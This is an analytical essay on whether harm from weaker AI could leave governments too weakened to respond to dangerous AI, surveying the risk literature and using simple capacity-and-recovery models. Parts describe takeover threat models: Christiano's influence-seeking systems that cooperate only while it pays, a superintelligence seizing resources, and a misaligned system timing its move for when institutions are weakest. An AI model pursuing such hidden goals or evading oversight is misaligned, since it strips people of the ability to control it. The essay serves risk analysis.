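# How disruption from weaker AI could reduce institutions' capacity to respond to dangerous AI

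## The claim, its origins and the terms it uses

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers both the harm that present systems do, through lost jobs, fraud or disinformation, and the possibility that a later system will escape human control or give its users the means to ruin a civilization. Most authors treat one or the other, but a few connect them, expecting the harm from earlier, weaker systems to leave governments, agencies and courts less able to respond to a far more dangerous one. A society that could ordinarily have dealt with that system might by then be too divided, short of money and preoccupied with other problems to do so.

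The argument has five premises:

1. Companies, governments and private users adopt weaker AI widely before anyone builds dangerous AI.
2. Weaker AI causes serious disruption to employment, security or politics.
3. The disruption lowers the capacity of institutions to respond to new dangers.
4. Institutions have not regained that capacity when dangerous AI arrives.
5. Whether dangerous AI ends in catastrophe depends on how well institutions respond to it.

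The conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 17%. Critics reject different premises. People who expect AI to leap from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks deny that weaker systems will have time to change much. People who think the outcome depends almost entirely on technical work inside a few companies deny that it depends on institutions. The claim's defenders give the least attention to the premise about recovery, but the argument fails without it, because a recession that ended ten years before dangerous AI arrived would probably matter little.

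### Terms

Weaker AI means systems that can disrupt economies, security or politics but cannot themselves cause an unrecoverable catastrophe. A program that does an accountant's job or breaks into a hospital's network counts as weaker AI as long as society can recover from what it does. Dangerous AI means systems that can cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, either through people's use of them or through their own misaligned action, in which they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much of the literature instead uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. An AGI could count as either weaker or dangerous AI.

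"Takeoff" refers to AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a continuous takeoff, capability grows without a sudden jump, so people use weaker systems widely before dangerous ones exist. A continuous takeoff could still be fast enough to leave a legislature only one term to react.

Response capacity is the ability of institutions to notice a danger, agree that it is real, decide what to do and carry out the decision. State capacity is the narrower ability of a government to raise revenue, employ competent staff, enforce law and deliver what it decides. A government with plenty of state capacity can still respond badly if its leaders disbelieve a warning. Recovery time is how long an institution needs to regain its earlier capacity after a shock. The premise about recovery is that this time is longer than the gap between the disruption and the arrival of dangerous AI.

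### Disruption as a risk factor

Disruption from weaker AI would be what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an existential risk factor. The claim is not that weaker AI could end civilization by itself. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) paraphrases his definition of a risk factor as something that may not directly be an existential risk but can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce the ability to respond to one. The paper's example is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could push the combatants to build or use weapons that do. The EA Forum entry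 on the term also defines a counterpart, the existential security factor, which lowers the probability of catastrophe.

A factor's contribution to total risk is a difference between two conditional probabilities. Let X stand for an existential catastrophe and f for the severity of the factor. The contribution is then

Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its lowest attainable level),

or the amount of risk that would disappear if people removed as much of the factor as they could.

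Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangerous AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe when institutions are in their ordinary state and a 20% chance when they are weakened. If disruption from weaker AI has a 30% chance of weakening institutions and otherwise leaves them unchanged, the total risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%, so the disruption adds 3 percentage points. Now suppose the same disruption also has a 50% chance of strengthening institutions enough to reduce the risk to 4%. The total is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 10%, the same as without the disruption. Showing that disruption can damage institutions is therefore not enough to establish that it raises the risk, because the result also depends on how often it strengthens them and by how much.

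Nobody has good values to put into such a formula. *A critique of The Precipice*, a red-teaming exercise by four readers of Ord's book, objects that existential catastrophes have no precedent, so estimates of their probability get almost no feedback. It also objects that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. The four readers could not agree whether unreliable numbers are better than none. The objection seems right about the numbers, but the formula is still useful as a list of what one would have to find out.

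### How the argument took shape

The idea that dangerous AI will arrive in an altered world is older than the full claim. In June 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo published a list of 47 developments that might come before AGI and might matter for AI safety or policy. He had begun it as a project of the research group AI Impacts, and he complained in it that people reasoning about AGI tend by default to imagine it appearing in a world basically like the present. Several of the developments are direct losses of response capacity. Society could get worse at identifying problems and finding the truth about them, and governments could become generally less powerful and less competent. Other issues could draw public attention away from AGI, and a large war could make global coordination on AI policy difficult. Other developments on the list could increase that capacity, including better tools for prediction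 and coordination, and a convincing real-world failure of alignment that motivates more safety work.

Kokotajlo called the list a brainstorm and said he had spent little time evaluating any single possibility. The list shows that the relevant changes are easy to imagine but doesn't show that they are likely. He had also written that "almost everyone" expected the world to be importantly different by the time advanced AGI came. A reader replied that he expected, by default, a world much like today's in the ways that matter strategically. Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been overconfident and had generalized from the people he happened to have talked to.

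*What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by Paul Christiano on the forum LessWrong, had already given a reason to care about the state of the world at the decisive moment. It describes a gradual loss of control. Training selects AI systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends will also perform well, because that is how it gains influence. Such systems behave usefully for as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Meanwhile, society hands more and more of its work to machines, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less reason to cooperate.

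Christiano expects an unrecoverable breakdown to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. That would be the first time recovery is impossible, and it would also supply the local shock that starts a cascade of failures. In the cascade he describes, a few automated systems fail in response to the shock. Their failures enlarge it and push more systems into conditions unlike those they were trained on. Frightened people, whose usual incentives have broken down, make further mistakes.

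On this account, the line between weaker and dangerous AI depends on the state of society. A society might survive a system in a calm year but not the same system in the middle of a war, so losing capacity in effect makes AI dangerous sooner. This is a strong form of the premise that outcomes depend on institutions. It gives less support to the premise that weaker AI does the damage, because none of Christiano's examples of vulnerability has to involve AI. He also does not think that robust institutions would be enough. In the discussion under the post, he worried that one way of telling the story makes unity and stability seem like "a solution rather than a stopgap".

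Christiano also suggests in the post that societies may not manage to respond until they get a clear warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but small enough to survive. But he adds that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one. Handling weaker AI well could therefore leave people less alarmed about what follows.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were the first of these authors to draw the causal pathways from existing AI in detail. They wrote before chatbots were in general use, and mostly had in mind recommender algorithms, surveillance tools and AI for cyberattack and defence. In one pathway, social media polarizes voters, which makes legislators unwilling to compromise and laws on pressing problems, including existential risks, harder to pass. In another, disinformation erodes trust in democratic procedures and so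 hampers any response that relies on them. They also mention the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes are common. In a further pathway, rivalry between states drives an AI arms race, which takes money and attention away from other dangers and tempts developers to cut corners on safety, up to the point where someone builds an unaligned AGI.

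Their diagram makes relations between states the most important node, with effects on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. Cyberattacks count only through their effect on those relations, so a ransomware attack that paralyses a ministry would not register as a risk factor at all. That looks like an omission, given how much a response depends on working ministries. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are frank about the status of the whole scheme. They call it a hypothesis and any ranking of the pathways "speculative at best". They also deliberately leave AI's benefits mostly aside, which means that they do not estimate a net effect. (The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes collapse, is a close relative.)

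The economist Samuel Hammond reached a similar conclusion from the theory of the state. In the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he complains that discussion of AI safety is limited to AI's direct effects. He compares this to the "internet safety" debates of the early 2000s, which covered identity theft and cybercrime but not the internet's effects on politics, such as the Arab Spring. He argues that institutions owe their size and shape to the costs of bargaining, searching for information, monitoring and enforcing, and that AI changes all of these costs at once, faster than institutions can adapt.

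Hammond expects the net result to be that liberal governments weaken relative to the rest of society, for two reasons. Private firms adopt AI much faster than governments do, and constitutional rights constrain the state more than they constrain companies. For example, if AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an American defendant from it, while an employer could quietly run it on a recording of an employee's face. Hammond also reports contrary evidence that easier monitoring can build up a state. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that, as railways and telegraphs spread across the United States between 1817 and 1905, politicians' growing ability to monitor distant officials was an important driver of the federal bureaucracy's growth.

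Hammond's claim is about relative capacity. A government could process benefits faster than ever and still lose ground to the companies it is supposed to regulate. Relative capacity is the important measure when a government needs to restrain a company that is about to release a dangerous system, but absolute capacity matters more for keeping a population fed and calm in an emergency. Hammond's argument does not show that absolute capacity must fall.

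In the third part of the essay, Hammond sketches what happens up to about 2045 if the American government barely changes. Regulators cannot keep track of the activity they oversee, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, and tax revenue declines as income shifts from labour to capital, but there is no single collapse. People who can afford it buy private security, schooling and arbitration. Hammond cites ride-hailing in New York as a small-scale precedent. Taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and governance of the market passed from a public commission to competing platforms. At the end of the scenario, engineers finish training a superintelligence and, although they know the danger, switch it on because nobody is left to stop them. Hammond concludes that the order of AI risks matters because the intermediate stages may upend the institutions people will need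 at the last one.

Erosion by substitution is more worrying than a crash in one respect, because most people would get better services as it went on, leaving few visible harms that might prompt a repair. The scenario's long timeline limits what it can support. Hammond allows more than two decades, in which the biggest models prove controllable and superintelligence stays out of reach. If dangerous AI came much sooner, there would be less of this slow erosion, but also less time to recover from any sharper shock.

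### Leicht's version

Anton Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* gives the fullest direct statement of the claim. He places the dangerous period between AGI, by which he means AI that does human-level economic work at scale, and superintelligence, which he associates with superhuman planning, research and innovation. He thinks this period will probably last years at least, because firms need time to deploy AGI, computing capacity takes time to build and further technical breakthroughs may be needed. He says that readers who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, can set his argument aside.

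A capable government could use that interval to influence whether and how anyone develops superintelligence, because advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power and electricity and is hard to hide. Leicht names three disruptions that might spoil this opportunity.

The labour disruption comes from AI agents that employers can use as drop-in remote workers. These agents would displace white-collar employees across regions and countries, including young, wealthy and politically well-connected people whom governments cannot easily ignore. Leicht fears that the response would be radical policies, from crackdowns on AI to unsustainable social spending. He compares this to the difficulty of making sound industrial policy during the upheavals of the mid-1800s.

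The geopolitical risk comes from unequal access to AI. Middle-sized powers without frontier AI might fall behind quickly, and countries whose economies rely on selling remote digital services could lose whole industries. Once AGI matters in military planning, a state may attack a rival before the rival pulls ahead. Leicht cites Japan and Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914 as cases in which fear of a rival's coming technological advance contributed to escalation.

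Institutional failure, the last of the three, can happen without a crisis. Legislatures and bureaucracies may be too slow to understand what they are supposed to govern. Leicht doubts that wake-up calls will correct this, because once AGI is in wide use they will come all day on all kinds of issues, and "it will be hard to tell the ones that really matter apart". Even a wake-up call that did move legislators might come too late for the state to build the capacity to act on it.

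Leicht expects disruption to make politicians much more receptive to drastic measures, some prudent and some disastrous, rather than to paralyse them. He thinks that serious proposals about superintelligence will become politically viable only after AGI has made AI a leading issue. The same events would then make governments more willing to act while impairing their judgement about what to do. In his essay, Leicht argues for this from analogy and general plausibility. He does not measure how much any of the three disruptions reduces a government's ability to decide well, and his historical cases are one-line comparisons. The essay's contribution beyond earlier work is an explanation of why warnings might fail when there are too many of them.

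### Which transformation comes first

If early disruption shapes the later response, the order in which AI changes the world matters in practice. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Oliver Sourbut, compares three paths. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI.

On the path called the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough, and AGI arrives in a world with much the same decision-making institutions as today's. In that case, preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. On the turbocharged-economy path, AI drives growth in many sectors and makes large numbers of people redundant before any intelligence explosion. By then, AI is a far bigger political issue, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and quite different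 groups may hold power. On the epistemics-first path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so plans that rely on today's ways of doing those things become a poor use of effort.

The claim about weakened institutions is strong only on the latter two paths. Forethought thinks it a mistake to bet on the silent path, arguing that technology rarely advances in large jumps and that present systems already seem close to those that could power important changes. It grants that preparing for the silent path may offer unusual leverage, since few others would be doing so, but doubts that people today are well placed to use that leverage. The argument from past technology is reasonable as a prior, but it does not show that the changes will be large enough to disable a government.

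Forethought argues that early change could help or harm society. The turbocharged economy could make a society richer, less corrupt, more aware of AI and more willing to pay for safety. It could also produce a growing class of unemployed people, small elites that make key decisions out of sight, and wars over new technologies. AI in the information system might help people reason or might manipulate them. Forethought concludes that the early transitions are worth influencing, partly because they are easier to predict than later ones and partly because people cannot go back and work on them later. It may also be possible to change the order of the transitions, Forethought adds, for instance by speeding up coordination tools relative to progress towards superintelligence.

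Lizka, introducing the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that most preparation for advanced AI could turn out nearly worthless if earlier systems transform the world. Among the things people might then wish they had done, she lists both laying the groundwork to use enormous political will and preparing for government inadequacy. Planners therefore have to allow for either strong political will or inadequate government.

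The opposing view is that harm from weaker AI makes governments act, because each bad incident serves as a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. On this view, institutions would be stronger when dangerous AI arrives if weaker AI had caused serious disruption than if it had caused little.

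## How earlier damage could make a later response fail

Disruption from weaker AI may harm institutions or prompt people to improve them, but either effect changes how well they can respond to dangerous AI only if it lasts until dangerous AI arrives. Two simple models help show when it would last. Both use illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured the real values.

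### A response as four steps

In the first model, the four parts of response capacity (noticing, agreeing, deciding and carrying out) are steps that must all succeed. If each step independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole response succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If disruption lowers each chance to 80%, the response succeeds only about 41% of the time. The institutions might still look healthy to someone who examined the steps one at a time, because each step would usually succeed.

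The chance that a response works depends on how widely the damage spreads. If one step's chance of success falls to 80% and the other three stay at 90%, the response still works 58% of the time. A cyberattack on a single ministry might weaken only one step, while a long depression could weaken several at once by cutting staff, dividing parties and using up ministers' time.

In practice the steps would be correlated, because money, competent staff and public trust help with all of them, so the simple multiplication is too pessimistic. For example, a society might spend half its time in a good state, where each step works 95% of the time, and half in a bad state, where each works 65% of the time. Each step would still work 80% of the time on average, but the whole response would work about 50% of the time instead of 41%. The response succeeds more often because more of the failures happen in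 the same attempts, and one failed step is already enough to make an attempt fail.

Second attempts are less useful because a failed response suggests the society is probably in the bad state. If that state persists, the next attempt has only about a 30% chance of working. A government's failure to handle weaker AI would then be a bad sign for its handling of dangerous AI, even if the two problems had little in common.

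The model probably overstates what a response requires. A minister may be able to act on an agency's warning before the public agrees that there is a danger, and one institution can succeed where another fails. If two agencies each have an independent 80% chance of noticing a danger, the chance that at least one notices is 96%. The model fits best where a step has no substitute, as when a response needs a new law and the only body that can pass it is a divided legislature.

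### Damage and recovery

The four-step model has no time in it, so it cannot show whether damage from one year still matters several years later. For that, let C be an institution's capacity and C* its ceiling, the level that its present laws, budget and staff can sustain. Between shocks, capacity recovers towards the ceiling at rate r:

dC/dt = r(C* − C).

Shocks arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and each removes a fraction δ of whatever capacity is left. Average capacity settles where repair balances damage, which is at

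C*·r/(r + λδ).

If r = 0.5 a year, an institution closes half of any gap in about 17 months. If each shock removes a tenth of its current capacity, two shocks a year leave average capacity at about 71% of the ceiling, and six leave it at about 45%. No single shock is severe, but capacity stays low because the next one comes before the institution has recovered from the last.

If the six shocks a year then stopped, capacity would climb from 45% to about 80% of the ceiling in two years and about 96% in five. A dangerous system that appeared five years after the disruption ended would therefore face institutions that had almost fully recovered, while one that appeared after six months would not. The formula depends on λδ/r, the rate of damage divided by the rate of repair, so preventing two of every three shocks does as much good as tripling the speed of recovery.

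Institutions can at times be much weaker than their average capacity suggests. One shock every two years that removes 40% of capacity does the same average damage as two shocks a year that remove 10% each, but it makes capacity fall much lower. The average might be a fair guide if dangerous AI arrived at a random time, but a hostile government or a misaligned system that could choose its moment would wait until capacity was lowest.

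So far the ceiling has been fixed, which rules out learning from shocks. Suppose instead that each shock leads to a reform that, four years later, raises the ceiling by 5% of its original level. With two shocks a year, starting from full capacity, average capacity changes as follows, as a percentage of the original ceiling.

| Years since the shocks began | Without reforms | With reforms |
|---|---|---|
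| 2 | 78 | 78 |
| 5 | 72 | 74 |
| 8 | 72 | 91 |
| 12 | 71 | 118 |

With reforms, capacity stays below its starting level for a little over nine years and is above it afterwards. Two people who accept every number in the table could therefore disagree about whether the disruption made a catastrophe from dangerous AI more or less likely, if one expects dangerous AI in year five and the other in year twelve. Halving the delay to two years makes capacity return to its starting level only about two years sooner, because the reforms still take time to add up.

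The example favors reform by assuming that the ceiling rises without limit, every shock produces a useful change, and damaged institutions legislate as quickly as healthy ones. Past crises have sometimes led to lasting reforms, but reform also requires people to see the harm and know what caused it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper about harm that builds up through repeated everyday use of AI, argues that such harm is harder to recognize and attribute because it develops gradually. Slow damage might therefore lower capacity without triggering the reforms in the right-hand column.

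### Why slow institutions may not catch up

Institutions' recovery is measured in calendar years, but AI itself may speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this timeline, the bombing of Hiroshima comes about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

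If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. Problems arise from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. In their second thought experiment, the same technologies arrive over a century of normal length, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have just as many decisions to make, with less time to understand each development.

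The recovery model gives the same result. With two shocks a year, capacity averages 71% of the ceiling. It stays at 71% if shocks and repairs both become ten times as frequent, but falls to 20% if only the shocks do. An institution's recovery time can therefore become a serious problem even if it hasn't increased.

Repair would probably lag for several reasons. Institutions often run on fixed schedules, some of them set by law. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on authorizing the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency was trying to move quickly in an emergency, but it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and political terms usually last years. Institutions also learn largely by trial and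 error over human lifetimes, which is too slow if the consequences of one error are still unfolding when the next decision is due.

This argument supports the premise about recovery better than the premise about disruption. The great acceleration begins with AI that can replace researchers, and by then dangerous AI may be close or already present. A government could therefore go through several years of manageable disruption from weaker AI, then find that it has months rather than the years it expected to repair whatever is still broken. But for the damage to be deep by then, weaker AI must already have outpaced institutions while technology in general was advancing at about its usual rate.

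MacAskill and Moorhouse also give reasons to expect capacity to rise. They think AI's effect on human reasoning will be mixed but probably positive overall. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, so a society that gained much of AI's wealth before the catastrophic risks arrived should behave more cautiously. They also expect performance on different challenges to be correlated. For example, if AI improves collective reasoning, leaders become less likely to mishandle other challenges. But they warn that AI able to distort public reasoning may come before AI that can help to govern it.

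### Accumulative risk

In both models, damage weakens a society without destroying it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a process in which the damage itself ends in collapse. On this accumulative hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from smaller disruptions that build up, and the event that triggers the final collapse may itself be modest. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

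Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how a system's parts affect one another, to explain how this happens. It begins with a perturbation, such as a software bug or a small trading error. The effect then propagates to whatever depends on the part that failed. The disturbance grows into a cascade as failures overload other components or AI systems build on one another's mistakes. If the cascade pushes the system past a critical threshold, the system shifts to a different state, as when a glass shatters under increasing pressure. She applies this to economic, political and military systems, where trouble in one can spread to the others.

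Her illustration is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", short for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040. Governments have proposed a universal basic income, but political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have kept it from working well. Fabricated material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc.

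In one scenario, AI has already destabilized financial markets and disinformation has created widespread distrust when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause the markets to collapse, and people riot. Distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a global response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may not recover.

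The scenario's figures are assumptions, and the story shows how its parts could fit together but not how likely that is. In the story, the blackout happens when societies can no longer agree or coordinate, so the order of events matters as much to the response as the size of the attack does.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a similar definition for what it calls gradual loss of control. In its example, AI takes over so much work that people can no longer pay for basic needs. The paper argues that society can do little to prevent this at the source because it wants the benefits of capable AI. Most of the risk management must therefore happen later, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Those tasks fall to governments, and the disruption may be reducing their capacity to carry them out.

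Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of civilization. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her reply shows that harm can spread widely, but not that it would be permanent.

The other objection is that so many interacting disruptions would be impossible to track or predict. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it directs people to monitor critical thresholds and look for early signs of instability. But she leaves others to find the thresholds, and says that simulations have yet to substantiate the hypothesis. Until someone does that work, nobody could tell from the monitoring whether a society was near collapse or in a temporary decline.

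The claim about weakened institutions combines parts of both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses, since damage accumulates and then a separate danger arrives. In the recovery model, the repair rate is fixed, so average capacity can fall a long way but never reaches zero. For accumulative collapse, Kasirzadeh supposes that a system's ability to correct itself declines as damage mounts. This can be added to the model by making the repair rate proportional to remaining capacity. Two shocks a year then leave average capacity at a little under 60% of the ceiling. With more than about five a year, damage exceeds repair at every level of capacity, and capacity falls towards zero.

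Accumulative collapse depends on something like that second version, in which damaged institutions lose the ability to repair themselves, whereas the claim about weakened institutions depends only on repair being slow. Evidence that societies nearly always recover from crises would count heavily against accumulative collapse, but it would not show that they recover in time to respond to dangerous AI. The objection from past civilizations is therefore much weaker against the claim about weakened institutions. A historian would count a state that regained its strength 15 years after a crisis as a success, but during those years the state might have been unable to stop a company from releasing a dangerous system.

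### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline leave out the people who would oppose it. He mainly criticizes Kasirzadeh's article and *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe institutions that may go on working efficiently but stop serving people, because they no longer need people's labour, taxes or military service. Jedlička objects that in both accounts feedback only makes the risk worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although periods of disruptive technological change have repeatedly provoked organized resistance.

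His examples include the Luddites, who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. He also cites present-day hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and screenwriters' collective bargaining over AI. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organize than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which society reacts to the expected approach of superhuman AI strongly enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before such AI exists.

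This criticism is somewhat too strong as a reading of the two works. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she asks how one could tell when stabilizing feedback is about to fail. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest but argue that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest before it could exert any pressure. They also doubt that one institution can safely rescue another. For instance, if governments supported people who had lost their incomes to AI, citizens would depend on the state, while the state would depend less on their taxes. This could weaken democratic accountability.

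Jedlička is right about the substance of the MISTER scenario, though, because nobody in it forms a party or movement that changes the outcome. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens resisting surveillance, but their resistance leads to more surveillance.

The criticism also applies, though less severely, to the claim about weakened institutions. The recovery model already includes repair, which reduces the risk, and one version also includes reforms, which do the same. But the model treats the number of shocks and when dangerous AI arrives as things nobody can influence. Unions, voters and protesters could reduce the number of shocks by slowing the adoption of weaker AI, or give institutions longer to recover by delaying dangerous AI. Either change could matter as much as faster recovery.

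However, resistance to AI can also reduce institutions' capacity to respond to it. Jedlička thinks it plausible that politics will divide between an "AI-loyalist" bloc, whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy because of it. A legislature split along those lines would find it harder to agree on whether a warning was genuine or what to do about it. He concedes that such conflicts could end in different ways, and that suppressing an uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, that past self-correction doesn't guarantee more of it, and that an attempted AI takeover could happen regardless of public debate. His argument gives good reason to reject a smooth decline as the default forecast, but much less reason to expect institutions to be in good condition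 when dangerous AI arrives, because some of the turbulence he predicts would disrupt the institutions themselves.

### What would break the mechanism

Institutions could keep most of their capacity through frequent shocks if they recovered quickly or if each shock were small. With six shocks a year, each removing 10% of capacity, average capacity would still be 89% of the ceiling if institutions closed half of any gap in about seven weeks instead of 17 months. If recovery stayed slow but each shock removed only 1%, the average would also be 89%. A long list of AI incidents is therefore weak evidence of lost capacity unless someone has also measured how much capacity each incident removed and how long the loss lasted.

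Earlier damage would also make no difference if even an undamaged institution could not have met the danger. In Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence gains computing resources, uses them to become more capable, and with each cycle reduces the chance that anyone outside can intervene. If that process could begin as soon as the system was running, a well-run government would do no better than a weakened one from then on. Institutions could still prevent or delay the system's construction, so whether earlier damage matters depends partly on whether the danger is visible before the system exists.

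If institutions could affect the outcome in only one case in five, the fall from 66% to 41% in the four-step model would lower the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by 5 percentage points instead of 25. The drop would also be smaller if dangerous AI were easy to contain, because even a badly weakened government could contain it.

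## Attention and staff used up by other crises

An emergency can weaken a government's response to a later danger, even if it damages no institution, by occupying the people who would otherwise be preparing for that danger. The recovery model represents this as slower repair. With two shocks a year, halving the speed of repair lowers average capacity from about 71% of the ceiling to 56%, even if the shocks are no worse.

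Preparation for future emergencies is especially likely to suffer because it tends to get whatever time current emergencies leave. Suppose a contingency office spends 60% of its staff time on current emergencies and 40% on preparation. If the work on current emergencies grows by a third, it takes up 80% of staff time, and the time for preparation halves.

### Limited attention at the top

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that governments have limited attention because people do. People can keep only a few things in short-term memory, so they deal with problems one after another and are bad at comparing them. Governments partly escape this limit by dividing work among specialist committees and agencies, which can handle many subjects at the same time. But major policy changes in the United States require the president, Congress or the courts, which can take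 up only a few issues at once. Policy in a neglected field therefore stays almost the same while conditions change and errors build up, until the government makes a large correction.

On this account, interest groups, agencies and researchers send officials far more information than they can use, and the hard part is deciding what to ignore. Whether officials act on a warning depends partly on what else is on the agenda. Jones and Baumgartner call this a crowding effect, in which a signal strong enough to prompt action in a quiet period may fail to do so in a busy one. The amount of evidence about dangerous AI needed to move a government may therefore vary with what else it is dealing with. Leicht feared that too many wake-up calls about AI would obscure the important ones, and a war or a banking crisis could do the same.

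Competing crises affect some of the four steps of a response more than others. A specialist agency can keep noticing dangers while ministers are busy, but decisions that only ministers can make have to wait.

Jones and Baumgartner also give reasons to expect poor choices about which problems to prioritize. They point out that more Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in the attacks, yet most people would recoil from moving money from homeland security to road safety. They add that a government focused on terrorism would also struggle to weigh the danger of pandemic influenza properly.

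The evidence comes from American records of congressional hearings, laws, budgets, news reporting and public opinion from roughly 1945 to 2000. Limited attention would produce long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. The same pattern could appear if the problems came in bursts, so identifying the cause also requires a separate measure of the information reaching officials.

Jones and Baumgartner are nonetheless fairly optimistic about democracies, because people hurt by a neglected problem complain until politicians respond, and over time governments correct many of their errors. This is reassuring about harms that recur and that a society can survive, but much less so about dangerous AI, because the correction usually comes after the harm has built up. Governments can also overreact when they do pay attention. Jones and Baumgartner cite the invasion of Iraq over its supposed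 weapons of mass destruction as an example.

### Pandemic planning and a no-deal Brexit

Britain's pandemic preparations are an unusually well-documented case of one emergency taking staff from another. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, health bodies and local services took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. It produced 22 detailed lessons, and its organizers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. In March 2017, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons, with a deadline of early 2018.

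The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) covers much of what happened next. In November 2018, the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit, told the board that Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, had grown considerably and would continue. The chair reminded members not to neglect other areas while giving priority to one, but the board then did not meet for a year. In January 2019, the secretariat paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential activities.

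After the year's gap, officials recognized a need to "re-invigorate the Board", but it did not meet again until 23 January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. A progress table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 lessons as still incomplete. The unfinished work included plans to expand health and social care in an emergency. In *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the BBC's Jim Reed counted almost 20 pandemic workstreams that the Department of Health had slowed, paused or stopped, including plans to prepare care homes for severe influenza. According to Byline Times (2023), two experts who reported to the inquiry found that no-deal planning had delayed or paused a "significant majority" of the pandemic work begun in 2017.

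There were also delays outside London. Scotland's equivalent board had met every two months but held no meetings between November 2018 and June 2019, because officials were unavailable, Yellowhammer took priority, or both. Northern Ireland paused its work on health and social care throughout 2019 and had not resumed it when Covid-19 emerged. The Welsh board appears to have been waiting for the UK board to update the national pandemic strategy, so a delay to that update could hold up work in Wales even if Welsh officials had time for it.

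Yellowhammer clearly stopped work, but the work was also late for other reasons. In August 2017, the head of the secretariat was already warning that the programme lacked resources, and by April 2018 ministers had let the deadline slip by a year. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. In Northern Ireland, an official blamed years of underinvestment for leaving the emergency-planning branch "not fit for purpose", and the region had no Executive from 2017 to 2020.

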